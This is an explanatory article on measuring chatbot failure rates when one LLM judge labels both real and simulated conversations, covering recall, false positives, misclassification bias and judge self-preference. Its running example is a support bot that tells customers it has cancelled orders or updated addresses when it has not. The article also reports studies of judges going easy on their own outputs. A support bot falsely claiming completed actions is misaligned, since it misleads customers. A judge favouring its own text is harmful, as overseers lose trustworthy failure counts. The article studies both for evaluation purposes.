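# Shared blind spots when one AI judge scores both real and simulated data

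## What is compared, and what the judge contributes

Before releasing a new version of a chatbot or other AI system, developers usually want to know how often it will fail in ordinary use. They can estimate this by simulating many conversations like the ones the system will have and counting the failures. After release, they can count the failures in actual conversations and see whether the simulation predicted them. Increasingly, both sets of conversations are read by another language model, which researchers call an LLM (large language model) judge. When the same LLM judge labels both sets, the exercise is a same-judge comparison. Its real side is the data from actual use, and its simulated side is the data that developers made or regenerated to stand in for it.

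The real and simulated failure rates each depend on the conversations and on how the judge labelled them, and the same judge labelled both sets. Close failure rates are therefore not enough to show that the simulation is faithful.

### The judge

An LLM judge is an ordinary language model prompted to evaluate a single response or a whole conversation. The prompt includes a rubric, which sets out the criteria and categories to apply, and often a record of the tools that the system being judged called, such as a lookup in an order database. The judge outputs a label such as "pass" or "fail", or a score, usually with a short reason.

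*Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) describes three ways to use an AI judge. It can pick the better of two answers, grade one answer alone, or grade an answer against a reference solution. Measuring failure rates calls for grading answers one at a time, because a preference between two answers does not show whether either of them failed.

Rubrics in commercial use can be quite narrow. *Building Customer Support AI Agents at 100M-User Scale* (Gupta, Pacheco and colleagues, 2026) describes how the digital bank Nubank checks its card-delivery bot on five points, including whether the bot verified the customer's input and whether its replies were concise. *Catching One in Five* (Zhang, Wang and Lei, 2026) studies a bot that takes food and drink orders. The bot's judge marks intent, brand voice and personalization as pass or fail, gives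 a reason for each, and can add a free-text note about a suspected bug.

People used to do this work, and they now do less of it mainly because of cost. In *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025), Feng, Wang and colleagues asked 20 graduate-level researchers to compare pairs of chatbot answers. Each comparison took 7.3 minutes on average in the easier set and 10.4 in the harder one. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) drew on 1.3 million conversations. Labelling a conversation is a different task from comparing two answers, but at seven minutes each, reading them all once would take about 150,000 hours. A small sample would not be enough, because the failures developers care about are often rare. If 10 in every 100,000 messages contained a failure, a sample of 1,000 would most likely contain none.

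*Incremental Summarization for Customer Support via Progressive Note-Taking and Agent Feedback* (2025) compared a GPT-4o judge with human annotators on 522 support cases, using an expert auditor's labels as the standard. The judge was about 15 times faster, and its labels were closer to the auditor's on almost every metric, even though the human labels were majority votes over three passes.

In research, the switch to LLM judges took about three years. In *What Are We Measuring in NLG?*, Yang, Feldhus and colleagues (2026) reviewed 3,334 conference papers on text generation. LLM judges appeared in under 1% of the papers before 2023 and in 46% of those from 2025. Only 43% of the 2025 papers used human evaluation, and just 16% reported checking the judge against people.

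### Three kinds of simulated data

"Simulated" can mean quite different things, depending on which parts of a conversation are artificial. This matters because in those parts the judge reads something other than what it would read in actual use.

**Real conversations with a regenerated last response.** The developer keeps a real conversation up to some user message, deletes the reply that followed, and has the new version of the model write another. OpenAI's deployment simulation works this way. The user's messages are real, and so are the earlier replies, although an older version wrote them. The final response is artificial, and so are the conditions under which the new version produces it. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) caution in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* that the replay may not reproduce the state of the tools. For example, a web search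 rerun weeks later can return different pages. No user answers the new reply, so the data don't show how the conversation would have continued.

**Conversations with a simulated user.** A language model plays the customer, and the system under test answers it. The customer-service benchmark τ-bench works this way. *Screen Before You Serve* (Alcobaça, Rossell and colleagues, 2026) used the same approach to test Nubank's card-delivery bot. Software generated customers with their own aims and writing styles, who reacted to what the bot had just written. It also intercepted the bot's tool calls and returned invented results. The bot is the real one and chooses which tools to call, but the customer messages and tool results are artificial, and therefore so is the course of the conversation. The customer wrote at most 50 words in total in 89% of the real conversations, compared with 22% of the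 simulated ones. A single model, GPT-4.1-mini, then labelled 1,000 real and 250 simulated conversations as pass or fail for each version of the bot, which makes this a full same-judge comparison.

**Synthetic queries or test cases.** A developer or a program invents situations and tests the system on them. For the ordering bot that Zhang and colleagues studied, a program draws a scenario (such as a large group order, a dietary restriction or a cancellation), a language, a type of customer account and a length of five to nine customer turns. The bot's replies are real, but the customer's side of the conversation and the mix of situations are artificial. The test conversations cover 34 families of scenario and are split evenly between English and Mandarin settings by design. A failure rate on such a set is a rate per test case, and treating it as the rate in actual use assumes that the mix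 is about right.

### From a transcript to a rate

Suppose a furniture shop is about to release a new version of its support bot and is worried about one failure in particular, that the bot will tell a customer it has done something it hasn't. Under the rubric, the judge should flag any conversation in which the bot's last reply reports an action that is not in the tool record.

Before release, the shop takes 10,000 recent conversations and has the new version rewrite the last reply in each. In one, a customer asks for delivery to a different address. The new version replies that it has updated the address, but the record contains only an order lookup. The judge returns "fail", citing the missing update. In another conversation, the new version offers to pass the same request to a colleague, and the judge returns "pass". The judge flags 155 of the 10,000 conversations, a judged rate of 1.55%.

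A month after release, the shop samples 10,000 real customer conversations with the new version. In one, a customer who ordered two lamps by mistake asks to cancel one. The bot replies that it has cancelled the second lamp and that the refund will arrive within five days, but the record contains no cancellation. The same judge, with the same rubric, flags this conversation and 158 others, so the judged rate for real conversations is 1.59%, very close to the forecast.

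Suppose now that a patient and infallible reader goes through the 10,000 real conversations and finds that exactly 100 contain the failure. The true rate on the real side is then 1%, and the judge's work looks like this:

| | Judge flags it | Judge does not flag it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversation contains the failure | 60 | 40 | 100 |
| Conversation is free of the failure | 99 | 9,801 | 9,900 |
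| Total | 159 | 9,841 | 10,000 |

The judge's recall (also called sensitivity) is the share of real failures that it flags, here 60 out of 100, or 60%. Its false-positive rate is the share of failure-free items that it wrongly flags, here 99 out of 9,900, or 1%. (Some papers report specificity instead, which is one minus the false-positive rate.) Missed failures lower the judged failure rate and false alarms raise it. This judge misses 40 failures but raises 99 false alarms, so it overstates the true rate by more than half. Even a 1% false-positive rate produces more false alarms than misses here because there are 9,900 failure-free conversations and only 100 failures.

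No reader is infallible, so in practice "true" means what careful human review would find, and people are inconsistent too. When Feng and colleagues applied their consistency test to human evaluators, about a third of the preferences on complex tasks changed when the two answers switched order. To address this problem, Nubank has three analysts label each item and takes the majority label. Human labels are therefore best treated as an estimate of the true rate, with some error of their own.

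### How researchers report a judge's reliability

Zhang and colleagues observe that reports of judge reliability almost always give agreement with human ratings, which is how often the judge and a person reach the same verdict on the same item. Most studies do not report recall.

The habit goes back to MT-Bench, a set of 80 two-turn questions that Zheng and colleagues introduced in 2023. They collected answers from six chatbots and had 58 people, mostly graduate students, say which of two answers was better. Excluding ties, GPT-4 agreed with the human choice 85% of the time and two humans agreed with each other 81% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. With ties included, the figures fell to 66% and 63%, where guessing would give 33%. GPT-4 thus agreed with people about as often as they agreed with one another, which did much to make LLM judges respectable.

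Later work is more guarded. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, tested 21 judges, including the leading models of early 2026, and collected about 541,000 judgments. On MT-Bench the judges agreed with people on 79% to 85% of items, so by that measure little had changed since GPT-4. The study also computed Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by luck. If *p*ₒ is the observed agreement and *p*ₑ is the agreement that two raters would reach by chance, given how often each of them uses each label, then

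κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ).

Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. On MT-Bench it lay between 0.38 and 0.51.

Judges do better on some tasks. In *Judge's Verdict*, Han, Titericz Junior and colleagues (2025) asked 54 models to score answers against a known correct answer, and half of them matched or exceeded the human level of agreement, a kappa of about 0.80. Mixtral 8x22B, an open model from 2024, ranked first. Norman and colleagues ranked the same model last of 21, with a kappa of 0.27, on JudgeBench, a test made up largely of harder questions with no reference answer. There is therefore no good reason to assume that a judge's reliability on one task carries over to another.

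The rarity of failures is a further problem for a same-judge comparison. In the furniture shop's table, the judge finds 60 of the 100 failures and is right on 9,801 of the 9,900 failure-free conversations, so it agrees with the infallible reader 98.6% of the time. A judge that never flagged anything would find none of the failures, but its agreement would be higher, at 99%, because it would be right on all 9,900 failure-free conversations.

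Kappa does identify the useless judge, which gets exactly 0, while the other judge gets 0.46. But kappa also changes with the failure rate. If half of the shop's conversations contained the failure, the other judge's kappa would be 0.59 and its raw agreement would drop below 80%, even though its recall would still be 60% and its false-positive rate 1%. Neither kappa nor raw agreement can therefore replace the two error rates.

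*Balanced Accuracy* (Collot, Fraser and colleagues, 2025) describes two judges that researchers at Meta tried on 1,000 items, 83 of which were violations. One judge was right on 90% of the items but missed 36 violations. The other was right on only 85% but missed 20, with about twice as many false alarms. A developer who chose by overall agreement would have taken the judge that missed more violations. At Nubank, a judge with a short hand-written prompt was right 69% of the time on a question where always giving the most common label would have been right 78% of the time. Gupta and colleagues raised its accuracy to 89% by having software rewrite the prompt based on analysts' comments.

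A judge can have both high agreement and high recall, particularly where failures are common. In *CXBench* (2026), a benchmark for customer-service agents in regulated businesses, an expert reviewed 120 development transcripts. The judge agreed with the expert on 88% of them and caught 89% of the procedural failures. But 93 of the 120 transcripts contained such a failure, so agreement mostly measured recall. At a failure rate of 1%, agreement almost entirely measures how the judge treats conversations without failures.

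The furniture shop has two totals, 155 flags on the simulated side and 159 on the real side. It does not know how many flags in each total are actual failures and how many are false alarms, or how many failures the judge missed. What can the shop learn about the two true rates when the two judged rates match?

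## When the judge makes the same errors on both sides

The furniture shop can learn a lot if the judge has the same recall and the same false-positive rate on real and simulated data, which this section calls equal error. Developers hope to get equal error by using one judge, and it is the best case for a same-judge comparison. Even then, a bad simulation can look like a good one when the failure is rare.

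### The case for one judge

An inaccurate instrument can still measure change. A bathroom scale that always reads two kilograms too heavy correctly shows how much weight someone has lost. Switching to a different scale halfway through a diet would spoil the comparison, even if the new scale were more accurate.

The same reasoning favours keeping one judge. If one model with one rubric labels both the real and the simulated data, a gap between the judged rates cannot come from a difference between judges. The developer also doesn't have to settle every borderline question in the rubric, because a judge that is too strict about a bot that says "I'll take care of that" is presumably too strict on both sides.

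Scoring two sets of texts with different instruments can create a large false difference between them. Yeste and Rosso (2026), in *Measuring Human Values in Text With Classifiers*, ran a classifier on 14,569 sentences from news articles and party manifestos to count appeals to values such as security and achievement. The classifier gives each sentence a probability for each value, and a threshold turns the probability into a yes or a no. Compared with expert labels, the classifier counted 39% too few appeals at the default threshold and 28% too many at a threshold tuned for a common benchmark score. Anyone who applied the first threshold to one set of texts and the second to an identical set would find about twice as many appeals in the second.

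Human labellers can cause the same problem. A separate team annotated each language in that corpus, and the teams found at least one value in 86% of the Hebrew sentences but only 30% of the French and English ones. These figures don't show how much of the gap comes from the texts and how much from the teams.

Judges also change over time. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) describes how Pinterest uses a language model to estimate each day what share of views go to content that breaks a given policy. Pinterest started with GPT-4-class models and has since moved to newer ones. A developer who switched judges between the forecast and the count after release would have to relabel the simulated data with the new judge. Otherwise the comparison would mix errors in the simulation with the effect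 of changing judges.

### What equal error does to a difference

Let *p* be the true rate, *r* the judge's recall and *f* its false-positive rate. The judge flags a share *r* of the failures and a share *f* of everything else, so

judged rate = *r*·*p* + *f*·(1 − *p*) = *f* + (*r* − *f*)·*p*.

For the real side of the furniture shop this gives 0.6 × 1% + 1% × 99% = 1.59%, as in the table. Shen, Balashankar and colleagues (2026), in *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges*, use the right-hand form, which separates a floor that does not depend on the true rate from a part that grows with it. Under equal error the floor is the same on both sides and drops out when the developer subtracts one judged rate from the other:

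difference between judged rates = (*r* − *f*) × difference between true rates.

Collot and colleagues describe the judge as a linear filter because it scales a difference by the factor *r* − *f*, which statisticians call Youden's J. The factor is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for a judge that flags failures and failure-free items equally often, whose labels therefore carry no information about the true rate.

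Actual judges vary widely on this measure. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) used two LLM judges to mark two smaller models' answers to exam-style questions. Estimates of J ranged from 0.67 for one judge on mathematics to 0.09 for the other on biology. If a judge's error rates were the same on both sides, a true gap of ten percentage points would appear as just under seven points in the first case and about one point in the second.

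The bathroom scale analogy fails here because the scale adds the same two kilograms to every weight, which leaves differences unchanged. Errors in a yes-or-no label depend on the truth, as Yeste and Rosso point out, because a false positive can occur only where the failure is absent and a miss only where it is present. The judge can miss more failures on the side that has more of them, and it can wrongly flag slightly more items on the other side, where slightly more items are failure-free. Both effects push the two judged rates closer together.

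In their worked example, a value appears in 14% of manifesto sentences and 6% of news sentences. A classifier with 50% recall and a 5% false-positive rate reports 11.3% and 7.7%. The average of the two groups falls only slightly, from 10% to 9.5%, but the gap between them shrinks from 8 points to 3.6. A developer who checked only the judge's overall count would therefore miss the problem.

### A fourfold error that looks small

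Suppose a failure occurs in 40 of every 100,000 real conversations but in only 10 of every 100,000 simulated ones. The simulation understates the failure rate by a factor of four, which is the kind of mistake the comparison is supposed to expose.

If the judge catches half of the failures and never raises a false alarm, it reports rates of 20 and 5 instead of 40 and 10. The difference falls from 30 to 15, but the ratio is still four. CTSpedia's *Measurement Bias*, a reference page on medical research, lists this as an exception to the usual shrinkage, since imperfect sensitivity leaves ratios of rates unbiased when specificity is 100% (no false alarms).

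If the judge also flags 0.05% of failure-free conversations (one in 2,000), each side gains about 50 false alarms per 100,000 conversations, because nearly all conversations are free of the failure. The judge then reports about 70 and 55. The difference is still 15, but the fourfold error now looks like a factor of 1.3. If the judge's recall then falls to zero, it reports only false alarms, 50 on each side, so the two rates agree perfectly without measuring the failure at all.

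The table gives the expected number of flags per 100,000 conversations for these three judges and three others, the first of them perfect.

| Recall | False-positive rate | Real side | Simulated side | Difference | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0 | 40 | 10 | 30 | 4.0 |
| 50% | 0 | 20 | 5 | 15 | 4.0 |
| 100% | 0.05% | 90 | 60 | 30 | 1.5 |
| 50% | 0.05% | 70 | 55 | 15 | 1.3 |
| 50% | 1% | 1,020 | 1,005 | 15 | 1.01 |
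| 0 | 0.05% | 50 | 50 | 0 | 1.0 |

Low recall mostly shrinks the measured difference between the two sides, while false positives mostly pull the ratio toward 1. Even perfect recall doesn't help much when the judge also produces false positives, since the ratio is still only 1.5. With a false-positive rate of 1%, like that of the furniture shop's judge, the two sides differ by about 1.5%.

Dividing both judged rates by *r* − *f* shows how far their ratio will shrink. The division leaves the ratio unchanged and turns each rate into *p* + *k*, where *p* is the true rate and *k* = *f*/(*r* − *f*). With 50% recall and a false-positive rate of 0.05%, *k* is about 100 per 100,000. The effect on the ratio is the same as adding 100 real failures per 100,000 to each side, so true rates of 40 and 10 per 100,000 give a ratio of 140 to 110. If the true rates were 40% and 10%, the extra 100 would hardly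 matter, and the same judge would report a ratio of 3.97. The ratio shrinks most when failures are rare, because *k* can easily be larger than the true rates.

Dobi and colleagues, who faced this problem at Pinterest, calculate that when 0.1% of views go to violating content, a false-positive rate of 0.1% makes about half of all flags wrong. With a recall of 90%, the measured rate would be nearly double the true one. They therefore tune the labelling prompt mainly to reduce false positives, while keeping recall above a minimum. As a rule of thumb, they stop relying on the raw rate once the false-positive rate reaches about a tenth of the raw rate. In the 40-versus-10 example, false positives make up 50 of the 70 flags on the real side.

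A false-positive rate this low is also hard to detect. A developer who tested the judge on 1,000 conversations known to be free of the failure would see half a false alarm on average, and none about 60% of the time. After seeing none, the developer would naturally conclude that the judge doesn't raise false alarms and that the ratio is safe.

The choice of judge can depend on whether the developer cares about differences or ratios. Of the two judges at Meta, Collot and colleagues prefer the one that missed 20 of the 83 violations, because its J was 0.61 against 0.49 for the other. It would preserve more of a difference in percentage points. But it wrongly flagged 14.5% of the failure-free items, against 7.5% for the other judge, so its *k* is larger (0.24 against 0.15), which shrinks ratios more. If the true violation rates on the two sides were 8% and 2%, a ratio of four, the measured ratio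 would be only about 1.2 with the preferred judge and 1.3 with the other.

### What the developer can still conclude

When the judge has the same error rates on both sides, the side with more failures will on average also have the higher judged rate, as long as the judge's recall (*r*) exceeds its false-positive rate (*f*). If *r* is below *f*, the direction reverses. This happens in the last row of the table, but the reversal is about 0.015 flags per 100,000, which is too small to notice.

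Absolute rates are much less reliable. In the example, the judge with 50% recall and a false-positive rate of 0.05% turns a true rate of 40 per 100,000 into 70, and a true rate of 10 into 55. It would be right only at a true rate of about 100 per 100,000, where the 50 failures it missed would balance the 50 false alarms. It overstates lower rates and understates higher ones. A developer who wants to know how many users a failure will affect can't rely on the judged rate, even if the real and simulated results agree closely.

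Exact agreement is more informative than this may suggest. If *r* − *f* is above zero and the same on both sides, two judged rates can be equal only if the true rates are equal. But developers see rates that are only close, and how close they need to be depends on *r* − *f* and *f*. The furniture shop had 155 flags on one side and 159 on the other. If the judge's recall were 60% and its false-positive rate 1% on both sides, that four-flag gap would mean a difference of about seven failures per 10,000 conversations. This would be a good forecast for a failure with a true rate of 100 per 10,000 on the real side, but if the true rate were 8 per 10,000, the same gap would mean that the simulation had missed most of the failures.

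### The same problem in epidemiology

Epidemiologists call equal error non-differential misclassification. They typically compare how often an illness occurs among people who were exposed to something, such as a chemical, and people who were not. The European Food Safety Authority (EFSA)'s *Scientific Committee guidance on appraising and integrating evidence from epidemiological studies* defines misclassification of an illness as non-differential when exposed and unexposed people are equally likely to be misdiagnosed. In a same-judge comparison, the two sides correspond to the exposed and unexposed groups, and the failure corresponds to the illness.

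The textbook rule is that non-differential misclassification biases results "towards the null", meaning towards no difference. *A New Method for Assessing How Sensitivity and Specificity of Linkage Studies Affects Estimation* illustrates this with an event that happens to 10% of exposed people and 5% of unexposed people. If the records have a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 95%, the relative risk appears to be 1.46 instead of 2.

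Some vaccine studies counted false positives in both of the groups they compared. According to *Biases in COVID-19 vaccine effectiveness studies using cohort design*, these studies identified COVID-19 hospital admissions from billing data, which included patients without symptoms who had come in for another reason and happened to test positive. Because both vaccinated and unvaccinated patients were miscounted this way, the vaccines looked less effective than they were.

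A developer who compares real and simulated data usually hopes to find no difference, so a bias towards no difference favours the hoped-for result. An epidemiologist is usually looking for a difference, so the same bias makes one harder to find, and a positive finding is if anything more convincing because it appeared despite the bias.

### Sampling noise is a separate problem

The figures in the 40-versus-10 example are averages. An actual comparison uses a limited number of conversations, so the counts will vary by chance even if the judge's error rates are exactly as stated.

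Suppose each side has 100,000 conversations. An infallible reader would find about 40 failures on the real side and 10 on the simulated side, a gap of more than four standard deviations, which is very unlikely to be chance. The judge with 50% recall and a false-positive rate of 0.05% would flag about 70 and 55. The standard deviation of that difference is about 11, so a gap of 15 could easily be chance. In roughly one comparison in twelve, the judge would flag more conversations on the simulated side than on the real side. The developer would need ten times as many conversations to establish the gap as firmly with this judge as with the infallible reader.

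More conversations would reduce this noise but not the judge's error. With 10 million conversations per side, the judge would flag about 7,000 and 5,500, and the developer would have a very precise estimate of the wrong ratio. Van Smeden, Lash and Groenwold (2020) explain in *Reflection on modern methods* that a larger sample brings an estimate closer to its expected value, which need not be close to the truth. An ordinary confidence interval around a judged ratio accounts only for the noise.

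The rule about bias towards no difference describes an average over many repetitions of a study. Jurek, Greenland and colleagues (2005), in *Proper interpretation of non-differential misclassification effects*, simulated 10,000 studies in which the true ratio of two risks was 1.5. Records of who had been exposed had a sensitivity and specificity of 80%. The average estimate was 1.28, as the rule would predict, but 19% of the studies produced an estimate above 1.5 and 9% produced one below 1. The errors here were in the exposure instead of the illness, but a developer with only one comparison likewise can't conclude that the true gap is larger than the judged one.

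Whitcomb and Naimi (2020) add in *Things Don't Always Go as Expected* that equal error means equal probabilities of error, and the realised errors will seldom match exactly. A judge with 50% recall on both sides might catch 24 of the 40 real failures and 4 of the 10 simulated ones, so its realised recall would be 60% on the real failures and 40% on the simulated ones by chance alone.

### When the rule fails

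The standard rule applies to labels with two values. If the judge gives scores instead, its errors can cancel. For example, a judge that adds half a point to every score on both sides still gets the difference between the average scores right. Van Smeden and colleagues make the same point about outcomes measured on a continuous scale. If a cutoff turns the scores into passes and failures, the errors no longer cancel. The cutoff can also make the errors unequal between the two sides, as Jurek and colleagues warn about continuous measurements sorted into categories.

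When a rubric has several categories of failure, a judge can create a difference between real and simulated conversations where none exists, even if it treats each kind of failure identically on both sides. Suppose the furniture shop's rubric also covers rude replies, and the judge mislabels one in ten of them as false claims of action on both sides. If false claims are equally common in both but rude replies are much more common in the real conversations, the judged rate of false claims will be higher in the real ones. Epidemiologists have a similar exception for exposures with more than two levels, where non-differential errors can exaggerate some effects and shrink others.

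The rule also requires the judge's errors to be independent of other errors in the analysis. They may not be if the developer uses the same model first to pick out conversations, such as all those about refunds, and then to find the failures among them. A model that misreads a conversation at the first step may well misread it at the second. Jurek and colleagues note that the rule also assumes no interaction with other systematic errors, such as a biased choice of which cases to study.

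The most demanding condition is that the error rates be exactly equal in both groups. Jurek and colleagues warn that even small violations can create a substantial bias away from no difference. In Yeste and Rosso's data, appeals to excitement and novelty were 4.8 percentage points more common in manifestos than in news, according to the experts' labels. With the benchmark-tuned threshold, their classifier's labels gave a gap of 8.5 points. Equal error rates can't enlarge a difference on average, because *r* − *f* can't exceed 1, so the classifier very probably erred at different rates in the two groups.

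The classifier and its threshold were the same for both groups. A judge's recall and false-positive rate are averages over the texts it scores, so they can differ between two sets of texts even if the judge is unchanged.

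## When the judge errs differently on real and simulated material

Suppose the furniture shop's judge catches 90% of blatant false claims, where the bot announces a cancellation it never attempted, and only 20% of subtle ones, where the bot did change the delivery date but falsely adds that it has also told the courier. If half of the real failures are blatant, the judge's recall on the real side is 55%. If 80% of the simulated failures are blatant, its recall there is 76%. Whether the judge errs equally on both sides therefore depends on the conversations as well as the judge, and a developer needs evidence before assuming that it does.

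### A hidden gap and a false one

When failures are rare, the judged rate on each side is close to *f* + *r*·*p*. If 1 marks the real side and 2 the simulated side, then

difference between judged rates ≈ (*r*₁·*p*₁ − *r*₂·*p*₂) + (*f*₁ − *f*₂).

If the judge has the same error rates on real and simulated material, the second bracket is zero. Otherwise, a difference in false-positive rates enters the comparison at full size, while a difference in recall is multiplied by the true rate. At a true rate of 20 per 100,000, a fall in recall from 80% to 40% removes 8 flags per 100,000, and a rise of 0.008 percentage points in the false-positive rate would add the same number back.

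The table shows two ways in which this can mislead a developer. All figures except recall are per 100,000 conversations.

| | True rate | Recall | Failures flagged | False positives | Judged rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden gap, real side | 40 | 50% | 20 | 20 | 40 |
| Hidden gap, simulated side | 10 | 50% | 5 | 35 | 40 |
| False gap, real side | 20 | 80% | 16 | 0 | 16 |
| False gap, simulated side | 20 | 40% | 8 | 0 | 8 |

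In the hidden-gap case, the simulation understates the failure rate by a factor of four, as in the earlier example. If the judge had erred equally on real and simulated data, the measured gap would have shrunk, but its extra false positives on the simulated data remove the gap completely. The judged failure rate on the real data is correct only because 20 missed failures offset 20 false positives. A developer who checked only that rate would become more confident in the judge.

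A tiny difference in false-positive rates, 0.020% against 0.035%, causes this. Even with 100,000 failure-free conversations on each side, a developer would see about 20 false alarms on one side and 35 on the other, a gap of only two standard deviations.

In the false gap, the simulation is exactly right, but the judge catches real failures at twice the rate it catches simulated ones. The developer would conclude that the simulation misses half of the problem, and might spend weeks repairing a simulation that works.

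### Self-preference

The best-known reason to expect unequal error is self-preference, a judge's tendency to rate text from itself or similar models too favourably. When the judge is counting failures, this bias would lower its recall on such text.

In 2024, Panickssery, Bowman and Feng found that among models judging news summaries, those better at recognising their own summaries also favoured them more. *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2024), by Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri, proposed familiarity as a simpler cause. It measured familiarity by perplexity, which is how unexpected a text is to a language model. Compared with human raters, LLM judges gave higher marks to low-perplexity (predictable) text, whether or not the judges had written it. *Large Language Models are Inconsistent and Biased Evaluators* (2024) found the same tendency when GPT-4 and human experts rated summaries.

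If this is right, the problem extends beyond a judge's own writing. Text from any language model is likely to be more predictable than text from people, so a judge might be more lenient toward whichever dataset, real or simulated, contains more model-written text.

Later work has questioned the size of the effect, partly because a strong model may give its own answers high scores that they deserve. To account for this, *Beyond the Surface* (2025) subtracts a reference score from the judge's score for its own answers, and *Play Favorites* (2025) uses a regression to compare the judge with an independent judge.

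Judges are also unsure about hard questions. A model that got a question wrong may struggle to recognise a wrong answer to it, whoever wrote the answer. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, tested this by repeating four earlier studies, including the one by Panickssery and colleagues, with a control. Wherever a judge's own answer was wrong or inferior, they replaced it with an equally poor answer from another model and asked the judge again. On average, this control accounted for 89.6% of the measured self-preference.

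Some of the effect remained after the control, and how much varied a lot between models. On one set of open-ended questions, Llama 3.1 8B gave its own inferior answers an average vote probability of 39%, but only 7 points of that remained. For Gemma 2 9B, 23 of 44 points remained. These are small models from 2024, and they were choosing between two answers.

Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, tested ten newer models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. To eliminate differences in writing style, they had each model pick 20 story ingredients from a list of 200 ready-made sentences. All ten models then scored the selections from 1 to 7. Seven of the ten gave their own selections higher average scores. The gap disappeared once the analysis adjusted for selection quality and judge strictness and excluded two judges that gave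 nearly everything similar scores.

The same researchers then told the judges who had made each selection, sometimes falsely. Judges scored selections about 0.4 points higher when they were labeled "your own selection" than when they were labeled "another language model", regardless of who had made them. A developer should therefore remove model names and similar tags from transcripts before judging them. But the experiment can't show whether familiar prose makes judges more lenient, because the selections contained no prose by the models.

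*Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Pombal, Rei and Martins, 2026) is the study closest to a failure count. Twelve judges gave yes-or-no verdicts on criteria that a program could check, such as whether a piece of code passes a given test. Among the criteria that an answer had failed, the researchers measured the share that the judge wrongly marked as passed. This share is one minus recall, so comparing it between a judge's own answers and those of unrelated models directly tests whether recall is equal.

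On the coding tests, GPT-5 missed failures in its own code 20 times as often as failures in unrelated models' code. The ratio was 6 for gpt-oss-120B, 1.8 for Claude Sonnet 4.5, close to 1 for Gemma 3 27B and slightly below 1 for Qwen 3 235B. Harder cases explain only part of GPT-5's ratio, which was still between 7 and 15 among items of similar difficulty, excluding the easiest group, which contained no cases for GPT-5. On a test of following simple instructions, eleven of the twelve ratios were above 1, but most were too close to 1 to rule out chance.

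How much such a ratio matters depends on how many failures the judge misses. Suppose it misses its own failures 1.5 times as often as those of other models. If it misses 4% of the others' failures and 6% of its own, its recall is 96% and 94%, and equal true failure rates would look nearly equal. If it misses 40% and 60%, its recall is 60% and 40%, and the other models would appear to fail 50% more often even though the true rates are equal.

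Pombal and colleagues also used medical conversations, where no program can check the answers, so they used a majority vote of five judges as the reference. Self-preference was somewhat stronger for criteria that describe a fault than for those that describe something good. This is a concern for failure counts, because their rubrics consist entirely of faults.

Familiarity now looks like a partial explanation at best. Pombal and colleagues found that self-preference was more closely related to answer length and a judge's ability to recognise its own answers than to perplexity. *Fairness or Fluency?* (2026), which studies judges that compare answers in different languages, reports correlations of only about −0.3 to −0.4 between perplexity and preference. One judge in that study still favoured English over Chinese when the difference in perplexity was the same.

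### When self-preference cancels

When the same judge scores real and simulated data, self-preference matters only if it affects the two differently, and that depends on who wrote the text in each.

In OpenAI's deployment simulation, the new model writes the final response in both the real and the simulated conversations, and the judge labels only that response. The judge is GPT-5 Thinking, which is closely related to the models it labels. If it is too lenient towards them, it should be about equally lenient on real and simulated responses. That would lower its recall, but the comparison would still be close to the equal-error case. The two sets of conversations still differ slightly because an older model wrote the earlier replies in the simulated ones.

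When the customer is simulated, the bot is again the same as in real conversations, but a language model rather than a person writes the customer's messages. The judge is supposed to assess only the bot, but it has to read those messages to do so. None of the studies above tests whether a model-written customer changes the verdict on the bot.

The risk is greatest when the judge assesses text that people wrote in the real data and a model wrote in the simulated data. This would happen if the furniture shop counted abusive customers instead of false claims by the bot, or if it compared a simulated bot with records of its human staff.

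An experiment with short stories suggests how large the effect can be. In *The Limits of Automatic Evaluation of Creativity in Large Language Models*, Tutone, Franceschelli and Musolesi (2026) collected 100 stories by people and 100 by five recent models, and had human readers and one LLM judge rate them from 1 to 5 without knowing who wrote them. The readers rated the AI stories significantly higher than the human ones on two of eleven qualities, authenticity and elaboration, while the judge rated them significantly higher on all eleven. For fluency, the readers' averages were 3.44 for the human stories and 3.63 for the AI stories, and the judge's were 4.43 and 5.

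The judge gave every AI story full marks on six of the qualities. Five different models wrote these stories, so the judge can't have been favouring only its own work. But this was a single judge, and literary quality is highly subjective. Balog, Metzler and Qin looked for a similar effect in a more factual task, deciding whether a passage is relevant to a search query (*Rankers, Judges, and Assistants*, 2025). Their preliminary test found no sign that LLM judges treated AI-generated text differently.

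A related problem can arise even when the judge wrote nothing on either side. Developers often train one model on another's output, and *Preference Leakage* (2025) found that judges favour models trained this way if the training text came from the judge itself, a model in the same family, a model the judge was built from, or a model built from the judge. The effect would cancel if the same bot writes the replies on both sides, but it might not if only the simulated text comes from a model trained on the judge's output. A developer could easily overlook this, because a model's name may not show what it was trained on. *Who Judges Matters* (2026) also cites evidence that judges favour models that merely behave like them.

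### Length, tone and formatting

Real and simulated text can also differ in superficial ways that affect the judge. At Nubank, for example, the simulated customers wrote much more than the real ones.

*Toward robust LLM-based judges* (Zhou, Huang and colleagues, 2026) separates bias from error. A judge makes an error when it misses a false statement because it doesn't know the facts, and it is biased when its verdict changes because of an irrelevant feature. The paper's benchmark, JudgeBiasBench, covers twelve biases, including a preference for longer answers, confident wording, citations and attractive formatting. For most of them, software rewrites an answer to add the feature, and a strong model removes cases where the rewriting changed which answer was better. The paper found consistent biases across 18 judges, though their strength varied considerably.

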